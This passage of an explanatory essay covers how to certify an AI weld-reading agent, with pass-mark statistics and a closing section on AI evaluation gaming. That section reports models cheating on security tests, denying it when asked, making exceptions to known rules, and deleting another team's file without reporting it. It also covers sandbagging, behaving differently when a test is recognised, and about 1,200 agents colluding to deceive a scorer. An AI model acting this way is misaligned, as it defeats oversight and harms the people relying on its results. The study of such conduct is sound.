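In *TheoPhysEval*, the best agent at first appeared to have failed several problems that it had solved. Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had set the problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. The corrected solutions matched the agent's answers in every such case, bringing its score to 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers also accepted more than one answer to two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use.

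Other physics tests have had similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers and found that some of the evaluations were broken.

An examiner should expect a good agent to expose mistakes in the master reports. But rechecking only the answers marked wrong biases the score, because corrections can only raise it. If the agent and the master report both mistake a crack for a ridge, the agent gets the mark and nobody rechecks the answer. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right, without knowing what the agent decided. If they change a master report, the examiner should re-mark everyone who has been tested on that specimen.

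Wherever possible, the correct answers should be established physically, either by making a flaw deliberately and confirming it or by having a laboratory cut the weld open. Experts can usually settle a physics calculation by reworking it, but looking again at an ambiguous echo may not tell them what caused it. A panel's majority can also be wrong. A majority vote of the PANI operators on what their specimens contained would have left out three real flaws, and successive analysts at Palisades accepted the same wrong explanation for 12 years.

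Panels are better at judging how clear the evidence is than whether a defect is present. If five specialists read a recording separately and split three to two over whether it shows a crack, the split is weak evidence about the crack but good evidence that the recording is ambiguous and that the agent should refer it. BINDT's two evaluators must keep working until they agree, which suits a candidate who has to give a definite report. For an agent that can refer, the master report should keep the evaluators' initial, independent opinions.

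The agent may also be better than the panel. It could correctly accept one sound weld that divided the specialists by luck, but luck is a poor explanation if it correctly classifies 29 out of 30 divisive welds whose true condition is known. The certifier could then reasonably narrow the range of cases that the agent must refer.

A correct verdict can also rest on a mistake. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a test of 39 models on 75 physics problems. The strongest models scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it. Similarly, an agent might reject a cracked weld because of a harmless ridge 40 mm from the crack. The verdict would be right, but the agent would have made a false call and missed a flaw. The examiner should mark the reported position, type and size of each flaw, and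 give no marks for a persuasive explanation.

### An examination for the weld-reading agent

The examination below follows the agent's scope. Every flaw is at least the minimum size, 10 mm long and 2 mm high, except in the group of small flaws.

| Recordings | Source of the answer | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sound welds, some with prominent ridges | X-rays, with a sample of the welds cut open | Accept |
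| Flaws clearly over the acceptance limit | Flaws made deliberately and confirmed | Reject |
| Difficult flaws over the limit, at poor angles, near a ridge or of a type rare in training | The same | Reject or refer |
| Flaws below the minimum size | The same | Unmarked, but recorded to measure the margin |
| Flaws within 20% of the length limit | Measured length | Refer |
| Scans over ten years of a crack that grows slowly | A series of virtual flaws | Refer |
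| Echoes that divided a panel of specialists | The panel's separate readings, and the metal where available | Refer |
| Scan gaps, or a metal test that contradicts the drawings | Faults introduced by the examiner | Refer |
| Some of the referral cases again, with a manager's note asking for acceptance | The original answer | Refer |

The examiner should test the system as the plant will use it, with three readings of each file and the separate program that enforces mandatory referrals. That program should catch every scan gap, so files with gaps reveal little about the agent's judgement. The echoes that divided the panel should pass all the automatic checks, so the agent has to recognise for itself that they are difficult.

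A single overall mark would hide dangerous errors. Suppose the set contains 200 sound welds, 100 with clear flaws and 100 that the agent should refer. An agent that accepts 20 of the flawed welds and gets everything else right scores 380 out of 400, or 95%, yet it has cleared one flawed weld in five. The examiner should set separate limits for missed flaws, false calls and unnecessary referrals. Accepting a weld with a flaw of the required size should be the most serious error, just as missing a mandatory flaw is for a human candidate.

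The limit on referrals stops an agent from passing by referring every weld. An agent that referred all 400 would miss nothing and make no false calls, but 300 of its referrals would be unnecessary. Referring a clearly cracked weld is safe because an inspector will read it, so it should count towards the limit but not as a missed flaw. The best agent in *TheoPhysEval* made a comparable error when, working without web search, it dismissed two solvable problems as impossible.

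A correct referral should earn full credit only if the attached note helps the inspector. "Low confidence" is too vague. A useful note would describe a possible crack 120 mm from the start of the scan, close to the inner ridge, with an echo that has grown since 2019. The examiner can test the notes by giving two groups of inspectors the same recordings and only one group the notes. If the inspectors with notes make worse decisions, the agent's referrals are unsafe even when it refers the right welds.

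The examination can also keep BINDT's requirement for at least one physical specimen, in a different form. A technician can scan several new welds at the examination centre, using the probe named in the certificate, and send the recordings to the agent through the inspection company's software. The agent cannot have seen these files before. If the company's file converter drops the raw waveform, the examiner may discover this before the agent is used at the plant.

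## Calculating how many test cases a pass requires

Each group of recordings in the agent's examination has to be large enough that an incompetent agent is unlikely to pass by luck. Examinations for people use very few specimens. The PCN practical for pipe welds may include only two, and a candidate who reads only half of such welds correctly would get both right a quarter of the time.

### Why a short test can be enough for people

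In the 1980s, the US nuclear industry designed short blind examinations for ultrasonic inspectors. The rules are in Section XI, Appendix VIII of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), measuring each inspector's detection rate precisely would have taken too many cracked specimens and too much time, so the designers chose a screening test instead. Candidates would already have had training and extensive practice, so the test only had to confirm that they had learned the job.

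The designers also considered how the test would affect the whole workforce. Earlier research had estimated that replacing poor inspection teams with good ones would reduce the chance of leaks more than turning good teams into excellent ones. A test that removed the weakest inspectors would therefore provide much of the safety benefit, while a much harder one might have left plants short of staff.

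These reasons are weak for an AI agent. It has not served an apprenticeship, and its success on a few specimens may not reliably predict its performance on the rest. For example, the network that found 97% of the flaw samples in one stainless steel pipe was nearly identical to one that missed every crack in another. If a weak agent passes by luck, every copy of it will be weak too. A strict test also wouldn't cause a shortage, since one good agent can serve hundreds of plants.

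### The Appendix VIII pass marks

An Appendix VIII examiner divides the specimens into "grading units", each with at least 75 mm of weld, and does not mark the units on the pipe. There are at least twice as many sound units as flawed ones, and candidates do not know how many flaws to expect. Cumblidge and D'Agostino give the pass marks for three versions of the test. The last three columns show the chance of passing the detection part for candidates who find 50%, 80% or 95% of flaws in the long run.

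| Flawed units | Candidate must find | Sound units, at least | Finds 50% | Finds 80% | Finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| 20 | 14 | 40 | 6% | 91% | almost 100% |

These chances come from the binomial formula. If a candidate finds each flaw with probability p, the chance of finding exactly k out of M flaws is [M!/(k!(M − k)!)] × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ. The chance of passing is the sum of this expression for every k from the pass mark up to M. A candidate who finds 80% of flaws has a 30% chance of finding exactly eight out of ten, a 27% chance of finding nine and an 11% chance of finding all ten, which add up to 68%.

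The pass mark falls from 100% to 70% as the test gets longer, because luck matters less. The designers rejected a mark of four out of five, which would have passed 19% of the candidates who find only half the flaws. All three versions are good at stopping such candidates but poor at separating those who find 80% of the flaws from those who find 95%, and even the 20-flaw test passes nearly all of both groups.

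Candidates must also keep their false calls within a limit. A candidate with a 68% chance of passing on detection and a 90% chance of passing on false calls has about a 61% chance of passing both. The designers wanted a high chance of passing for candidates who find at least 80% of flaws and make false calls in fewer than 20% of sound units.

Appendix VIII is much stricter with inspection procedures than with inspectors. A new procedure has to go through the equivalent of three personnel tests, and inspectors using it must find every flaw, which means all 30 if each test has ten. ASME added this rule after cases in which only one person could pass with a particular procedure and set of equipment. The NRC reports that the number of flaws sometimes approaches 100 in practice. An agent contains much of the procedure, so the procedure test is a better starting point for its examination than the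 inspectors' test.

### Showing that an agent finds 90% of flaws

Finding 30 out of 30 also meets a common statistical standard of 90% detection with 95% confidence. Under this standard, a system whose true detection rate is 90% or lower can have at most a 5% chance of passing.

If a system finds each flaw with probability 0.9, and the results are independent, its chance of finding all of n flaws is 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 flaws, which is slightly too high, and 4.7% for 29. The shortest test that meets the standard therefore has 29 flaws, and the system must find all of them. If the examiner allows one miss, the test needs 46 flaws, because the same system has a 4.8% chance of finding at least 45 of them.

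For any detection rate p, the number of flaws an agent must catch without a miss is ln(0.05)/ln(p), rounded up. This gives 59 flaws for 95% detection, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. The examiner can approximate this number by dividing three by the acceptable miss rate.

A test with only 29 flaws often fails systems that exceed the standard. A system that finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, and even one that finds 99% fails a quarter of the time. Using 46 flaws and allowing one miss raises the 95% system's chance of passing to just 32%. Using 200 flaws and allowing up to 12 misses protects both competent developers and the public, because the 95% system then passes 80% of the time and a 90% system only 3% of the time.

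The chance that a system which passes is good enough depends on who applies, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this chance is 95%. Suppose 100 agents take the 29-flaw test, of which 80 find 90% of flaws and 20 find 99%. On average, about four of the weaker agents and 15 of the better ones will pass, so about a fifth of the certificates will go to weaker agents. The examiner usually doesn't know the mix of applicants.

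Bayesian statistics makes that assumption explicit by starting from a stated belief about the detection rate and updating it with each result. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Meeting the 90% standard then requires detecting 28 out of 28 flaws, or 44 out of 45. Each of these tests uses one flaw fewer than its equivalent under the usual method.

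They also propose counting the written technical justification as a number of imaginary trials. In one example, experts decide that a justification is worth 20 trials with a 97.5% success rate, equivalent to 19.5 flaws found and half a flaw missed. If a test then adds ten real flaws and all are found, the combined results show a detection rate just above 90% with 90% confidence. The ten real flaws alone would show only 81%.

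This is reasonable for conventional ultrasound, but the figure of 20 imaginary trials is a judgement, and experts have much less basis for making it about a learned model. ENIQ expects machine-learning systems to need more test flaws in some cases. A certifier would do better not to count the weld-reading agent's justification as trials, and to use it to choose which flaws to test.

### Detection by flaw size

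A detection rate means little without the size of the flaws, since almost anyone can find a crack that runs most of the way through a pipe wall. Engineers therefore record whether each test flaw was found or missed, then fit an S-shaped curve of detection probability against flaw size. EPRI used a common type, the logistic curve, to analyse Appendix VIII results from reactor vessels.

For example, an agent's odds of finding a crack might be (a/1.5)⁴·³ to one, where a is the crack's height in millimetres. It would then find 15% of 1 mm cracks, 50% of 1.5 mm cracks, 78% of 2 mm cracks, 90% of 2.5 mm cracks and almost 99% of 4 mm cracks. If the agent were certified to find cracks of 2 mm or larger, it would fall short, but a test made up mostly of 4 mm cracks would probably not reveal this.

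The curve is an estimate, so engineers usually quote a more cautious flaw size, a90/95, at which they have 95% confidence that the probability of detection is at least 90%. *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data* (Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues, 2023), a review of machine learning in inspection, cites a neural network with an a90/95 of 2.1 mm on stainless steel welds. It would be wrong to compare this figure with the a90/95 for the 12 inspectors who read identical files, because a90/95 depends on the flaws and the recordings.

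Fitting a curve takes fewer flaws than running a separate pass-or-fail test at each size, as Gandossi and Simola point out, because results at one size help to estimate detection at the next. This saving depends on detection rising smoothly with size, which it does not always do for people. Some of the 12 inspectors tended to miss big cracks. A learned model that had seen few large cracks in training could have the same fault, and a fitted curve might hide it. The examiner should look at the individual misses as well as the curve, and include enough large flaws to notice if the agent misses them.

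### Missed flaws against false calls

An agent that rejected every weld would find 29 flaws out of 29. *MIL HDBK 1823A* (2009), a US military handbook on measuring detection, therefore also covers false calls, which are reports of flaws that aren't there. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) describes how to test either the detection rate or the false-call rate at a chosen level of confidence.

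The two errors are linked because most detection software scores each echo and reports those above a threshold. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 60 finds 90% of flaws and makes false calls on 2% of sound welds. Lowering the threshold to 40 might raise detection to 97% and false calls to 12%. Improving both figures at once requires a better model or better data, rather than a different threshold.

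Referral makes the choice less stark. The agent could reject welds that score above 60, accept those below 40 and refer the rest, though this takes up an inspector's time. The developer has to fix both thresholds before the examination, as part of the frozen version. Otherwise the developer could choose values to suit the test.

False call rates also depend on whether the examiner counts grading units or whole welds, so an agent that rejects whole welds needs a false call limit set per weld. The weld around a pipe 400 mm in diameter is about 1,260 mm long, enough for 16 grading units of 75 mm. If errors are independent, an agent that makes a false call in 1% of sound units would make at least one in about 15% of sound welds. At the 20% rate that the Appendix VIII designers had in mind, it would make at least one in 97% of sound welds.

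Missed flaws raise the same issue. If a weld contains three cracks and the agent reports only the largest, it has missed two flaws but correctly rejected the weld. The examiner should count flaws to measure detection and welds to measure decisions. Putting several flaws in each weld saves steel, but makes wrongful acceptance look rarer than it would be in service, where a bad weld may have only one flaw.

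### Results that count only once

All these calculations assume that each result is independent evidence. Running one recording 29 times does not give 29 independent results, because an agent that recognises the crack once will probably recognise it again. The repeats do measure consistency, which shows whether a second reading would help. It would help an agent that finds each crack half the time, but not one that always finds the same half of the cracks, even though both have the same average.

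The examiner can count repeated runs fairly by deciding in advance to mark only the first, or by requiring the agent to succeed in all of them. Marking the best run would give the agent extra chances. The weld-reading agent's three readings count as one run because they are part of how it works and produce a single decision.

Near-identical cases cause a similar problem. Suppose an examiner uses virtual flaws to make 300 files from ten real cracks, 30 files for each. If results on files from the same crack have a correlation of r, the 300 files are equivalent to roughly 300/(1 + 29r) independent ones. That is 77 files if r is 0.1, 19 if it is 0.5, and ten if it is 1. Nobody knows r before the test, and 300 successes in a row give little information about it.

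The safe rule is to count the ten cracks, and to treat a crack as found only if the agent finds it in every file where it is large enough to report. Appendix VIII applies a similar principle to steel. An examiner may not use the same length of weld in two grading units, and a unit meant to be sound needs at least 25 mm of sound metal on either side. Even separate cracks are not fully independent if one workshop made them all in one batch of pipe, so the examiner should use cracks from several sources.

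### The arithmetic of retakes

The US nuclear tests allow inspectors three attempts a year, although the original design did not include retakes. Someone with a 50% chance of passing each attempt has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three. A candidate who finds half the flaws has about a 5% chance of passing the ten-flaw test in one attempt and about a 16% chance in three.

Software can attempt the test many times. A system that finds exactly 90% of flaws has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-flaw test on a single attempt, but its chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰, or about 62%. A developer who submits 20 slightly different versions, none better than 90%, has about the same chance of obtaining a certificate if each version is tested on fresh flaws.

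The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a wrongful pass among the attempts. If the certifier allows three attempts, each can have a wrongful-pass chance of no more than 1.67%, so the agent must catch all 39 flaws in a 39-flaw test to pass. If the certifier allows twenty, each test needs 57 flaws. The certifier must fix the number of attempts in advance and count attempts by every version of the same agent, or the overall chance of a wrongful pass can exceed 5%.

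### A test plan for the weld-reading agent

The required detection rate should depend on how many dangerous welds the public would tolerate. Suppose plants give the agent 100,000 welds to inspect each year, and 500 of them have a flaw that calls for rejection. If the agent detects 90% of the flawed welds, 50 dangerous welds go into service each year, compared with five if it detects 99%. The 90% standard looks too low for an agent whose acceptances nobody reviews, so the plan below aims for 99%.

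Each recording of a flawed weld contains one flaw over the acceptance limit, and most of the flaws are near the minimum size or otherwise hard to detect. The agent may reject or refer these welds, so the only dangerous error is accepting one. All the results in the last column have at least 95% confidence.

| Recordings | Number | Most errors allowed | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed welds, 158 for each of the three flaw types | 474 | 1 accepted | The agent accepts fewer than 1% |
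| Welds with ambiguous echoes that it should refer | 153 | 3 accepted | The agent accepts fewer than 5% |
| Sound welds | 200 | 4 rejected | The agent rejects fewer than 5% |
| The same sound welds | 200 | 12 referred | The agent needlessly refers fewer than 10% |

A test with 299 flawed welds and no permitted errors would also show the 99% rate, but an agent that accepts only one flawed weld in 1,000 would fail it 26% of the time. With 474 welds and one permitted error, that agent would fail 8% of the time. The 1% figure applies to the three flaw types together. If the one error falls on a fatigue crack, the results for fatigue cracks alone show only that the agent accepts fewer than 3% of them.

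An agent has to stay within all four limits, so its chance of passing is the product of its chances of meeting each one. Suppose the excellent agent also accepts 1% of the ambiguous welds, and rejects 1% and refers 4% of the sound ones. It has a 92% to 95% chance of meeting each limit but only about a 76% chance of meeting all four, so the certifier will probably want to allow retakes. With three attempts, each would need 603 flawed welds instead of 474 to keep the overall chance of wrongly passing an agent under 5% if it accepts 1% of flawed welds.

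Software can easily read 827 recordings. The expense is in making 474 separate flaws, several times as many as in the largest US procedure tests. The test needs fewer than 474 pipes, because one specimen can hold several cracks and the examiner can insert each crack into a separate recording as a virtual flaw.

A certifier that can afford only 90 separate flaws should not add copies to reach the required number. If the agent accepts none of the 90, the result shows that it accepts fewer than 3.3% of such flawed welds, and the certificate should give that figure. The plant's operator can then decide whether that figure is low enough for the pipe in question, or keep an inspector reading every weld until supervised cases add more evidence.

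## How machines game an examination differently from people

The test plan for the weld-reading agent assumes that the agent has never seen the recordings before and reads them as it would at a plant. Evaluation gaming breaks that assumption. It means scoring better on a test than one's competence or normal conduct warrants, or deliberately scoring worse. Certifiers of human inspectors have dealt with it for a long time, and their rules show what kinds of cheating they expect.

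### How people cheat

Before a PCN examination, candidates prove their identity and sign an agreement not to pass on examination materials or take part in fraud. BINDT lets candidates bring their own flaw detectors, but they must first wipe any stored calibrations, formulae or inspection data and satisfy the examiner that the data is gone. They may not bring in phones, recording devices or their own computers. Examination centres may not use a specimen that trainers also use, since a candidate might remember where its flaws are.

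A candidate who cheats gets no results for the parts already completed and cannot sit another PCN examination for at least a year. The employer or sponsor receives a letter explaining why the examination ended early. A false statement on the application form, for example about training or experience, makes any resulting certificate void.

Most of these rules concern information that a person carries into or out of the room, but candidates can also copy from each other. In 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC discovered from similar answers that two shift supervisors at the plant had cheated in their written licence examinations, and it held the examination again.

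People have also falsified results at work. The builders of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline audited the X-ray records of welds made in 1975 and questioned nearly 4,000 welds. Some of the records were fakes. At a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, the director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel between 1985 and 2017. Much of the steel was for US Navy submarines. According to the US Department of Justice, the director thought it was "stupid" that the Navy required tests at −73°C. A harder examination probably wouldn't have prevented either fraud, because these people knew how to do the work properly.

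Certification bodies can be dishonest too, and rules for candidates are useless if an examiner sells passes. In 2024 ICNDT was drafting guidance on "fraudulent management" by these bodies.

### What a developer can do before the test

An AI agent's developer can game the examination before the agent takes it, most simply by training the model on the test. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, often happens by accident because AI companies train on much of the public internet, which includes many tests.

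In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set in style and difficulty, then gave both sets to a range of models. Some models did up to about 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models showed little difference. If a university published recordings of cracked welds with the cracks' positions, and an examiner reused them, a weld-reading agent could likewise have memorised the answers. Developers have no dependable way to delete one specimen from a trained model, whereas a human candidate can erase the data stored on a flaw detector.

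Training on material that merely resembles the test can also raise a score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which anyone can type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In one experiment, they kept the amount of extra training fixed and varied the share of it that came from Arena users. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test that closely tracks the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. A developer who knows which crack angles an examiner favours could likewise train an agent to do well on those without improving much on other welds.

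A developer can also enter many versions and publish only the best score. Before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 versions privately on Chatbot Arena, whose organisers gave only some developers this opportunity. A few of those versions may have been better than others, but luck alone would have raised the best score. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the 17-point gap, but a developer who published only the higher score would have gained four places.

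The inflation grows with the number of entries. Suppose identical entries score randomly around their true level, with a standard deviation of s. On average, the best of two will score 0.56s too high, the best of ten 1.54s too high, and the best of 27 about 2s too high. The margins in this experiment imply an s of roughly 10 points, so the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high.

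Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their statistical point doesn't depend on who makes it. A developer can still use its own recordings to pick the best of 27 weld-reading agents. That is ordinary engineering, and it does no harm if the winner is then tested on new recordings. The bias comes from using the same score to pick the winner and to certify it, which is also why a certifier has to count retakes.

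The version tested may differ from the one customers get. Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the two matched, and in April 2025 Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the model it had released. Freezing and identifying the tested version addresses this kind of substitution.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that could tell when a car was taking an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Checking the software's version number would not have exposed the difference, because the same software was in the car both times. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who had put portable instruments in cars and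 driven them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made its cars pollute less during emissions tests, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. An AI agent could come to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it.

### What the agent can do during the test

An agent exploits the scoring when it earns a good mark through a fault in the test, or by a forbidden shortcut, without doing the task properly. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes one form in which an agent solves a test by finding information that it would not have in the real setting. For example, an examiner might let the weld-reading agent search an archive for earlier scans and forget that the archive also holds an inspector's verdict on the weld, which the agent could then copy.

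Computer security tests show how much cheating can distort a result. In these tests, a model typically proves that it has broken into a practice system by reporting a short hidden code. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 such tasks to 22 models under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but they had cheated in more than a third of those passes, for instance by looking up a published solution. Without the cheating, the average was 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated at least once, and cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold.

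The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted cases of cheating in its own security tests in July 2026. It defined cheating as going outside a task's permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit, and it told no model to cheat. A separate AI model checked the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, for violations. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor could miss cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

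Some of those models appear to have known the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them. Clearer instructions alone would therefore not have prevented every violation.

Agents cheat less often on some kinds of task. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, including a test of cheating on more ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated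 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
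| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's result, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

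The best of these figures are encouraging for a certifier, because they show that current agents can complete a varied set of tasks with very little cheating. They do not measure how often the same models would cheat in a weld examination. The security tests involved different models and hard problems with a single hidden answer, which may encourage shortcuts. An agent that receives one recording and can only answer "accept", "reject" or "refer" has few shortcuts, but the risk grows with each tool and archive it can use.

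### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to show a model finished records of real work and of tests, and ask whether each one came from an evaluation. Some recognition may be unavoidable, because many safety tests involve high-stakes jobs that AI models probably do not do yet, which gives a well-informed model good reason to be suspicious.

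The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such figures are more informative when compared with the rate during real work, because a model that suspects a test everywhere cannot tell tests from real work.

A weld examination is also easy to recognise by its high proportion of flawed welds. The test plan has 474 flawed welds and 200 sound ones, while a plant might have one seriously flawed weld in 200. Human inspectors in blind trials have the same clue.

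Sceptics reply that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. The best evidence for this is a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They compared open-weight models' answers that mentioned being tested with those that did not. They also inserted remarks about being tested into the models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed. The effects were small at most.

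Other researchers found larger effects. According to the same review, Schoen and colleagues showed in 2025 that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, so part of the improvement after safety training may have come from awareness of the test. Aranguri and Bloom found in 2026 that such reasoning made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that when Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' awareness directly in 2025, the effects differed in size and direction from model to model.

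These results are compatible, because the studies used different models and measured different behaviour. The sceptics are right that a remark such as "this may be a test" does not prove that the model changed its answer. But experiments that insert or compare such remarks can only measure the effect of awareness that a model puts into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that the signals inside a model do not always match the remarks in its reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to react to signs of a test without mentioning them in its reasoning, which makes this problem easier to study.

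A model may even behave better in tests after learning how tests generally work. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored better on safety tests without mentioning that they were being tested. A developer who trains an agent on published descriptions of weld examinations could accidentally produce a similar effect, even if no examination recording leaks.

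Nearly all this research concerns conduct, such as refusing a request or hiding an action. Skill is harder to change at will. If an agent cannot distinguish a shallow crack from the ridge inside a weld, knowing that it is being examined will not help it, just as it would not help a person. A small network trained only to mark suspicious signals probably has no concept of an examination.

An agent that recognises the test can change how cautious it is more easily than how well it detects clear flaws. It might check earlier scans more thoroughly, refer more of the doubtful welds, or resist a manager's note that it would obey at the plant. Evaluation awareness is therefore a moderate threat to the agent's measured detection of clear flaws and a serious one to its results on referring doubtful welds and resisting pressure. Those results determine whether the agent can safely accept welds alone.

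### Scoring badly on purpose

An agent might also deliberately do worse in a test than it could, which AI researchers call sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers this, drawing on AISI's research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to the summary in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously. These findings reflect the position in December 2025, and newer models could differ.

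Deliberate underperformance by a model is difficult to detect from scores alone, because a low mark looks the same whatever caused it. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game", in which one team prepared models that might be holding back and another tried to identify which ones were. The game evaluated ten detection methods, and the auditors could not reliably tell the models that were holding back from those that were not.

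People sometimes feign incapacity, for example to claim compensation or avoid military service, so psychologists have tests for it. Examination candidates want to pass, so the law firm CMS is right about them when it remarks that strategic underperformance is not typical of people. The risk of deliberate underperformance depends on whether the candidate, or whoever controls the candidate, would gain from a low score.

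Hardly any developer would want an agent to underperform deliberately on a weld inspection exam, because the developer wants the certificate and an agent that holds back will probably fail. The exception is an exam whose result becomes a baseline for later versions. A developer could let the agent score just above the pass mark, so that a weaker later version appears no worse. Deliberate underperformance is a bigger problem in tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a low score counts as a pass.

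### People and machines compared

A person who sits an examination remembers a few specimens and can describe them to a friend, but a frozen agent that clears its notes after each weld remembers none and could take the same examination again without an advantage. Its supplier, however, may have a copy of every question. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer who runs its own model for Chatbot Arena receives all the requests that users send to that model. If the weld-reading agent runs on a rented model, an examiner who sends it 827 recordings may be giving the whole examination to a company that trains AI models. The confidentiality agreement that a human candidate signs would need to bind that company.

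Two people who make the same unusual mistakes have probably copied from one another, as the NRC suspected at Three Mile Island, but two copies of one agent should give similar answers anyway, so similarity is no evidence of cheating. Agents can also cheat in much larger groups. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation on a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A leaked specimen helps one candidate, or perhaps a dozen friends, but contamination helps every installed copy of the agent.

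People who cheat usually want a job, money or less work, and examiners can guess who is under pressure. An agent can cheat without any such motive. Developers often train models by rewarding high scores, and a model that finds a shortcut during training gets the same reward as one that does the work. Faisal reports that in research published by Anthropic in August 2026, models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. The developer does stand to make money, since a single certificate could allow it to sell its product to hundreds of plants.

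Some human cheats also lack an obvious motive of this kind. The metallurgist in Tacoma thought a required test was pointless and falsely recorded passing results. Claude Mythos Preview did something similar when it recognised a rule and made an exception for itself. A certifier should be wary of an agent that gives reasons for breaking a rule, even if the reasons sound sensible.

Cheating by an agent is often easier to detect than cheating by a person, because software can record every file the agent opens and every command it gives. Kouremetis could audit 1,518 attempts afterwards, whereas an invigilator has to notice a glance at a neighbour's paper when it happens. Questioning is much less useful. AISI found that most of its models that cheated did not admit it when asked. A model's written reasoning helps only as long as it reflects how the model reached its answer, and The Decoder notes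 that AISI, in earlier research, expected monitoring to become harder.

These records cover only what the agent did, so an examiner cannot tell from them whether the training data included the specimens or whether the developer held back 26 weaker versions. Signs of either would have to come from the developer's own records or from an unexplained drop in performance on new welds.

Deterrence is also weaker. A year's ban can damage an inspector's career, but it does not deter a program, and the developer may have replaced that version within the year. Warnings have some effect. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, then tried a sterner instruction that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight of the 22 models still passed by cheating under the sternest instruction, and the warnings increased cheating in four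 models.

The threat probably worked as a clearer instruction rather than by frightening the models. A certifier who wants such a warning should therefore include it in the agent's frozen version, so that it also applies to ordinary work.

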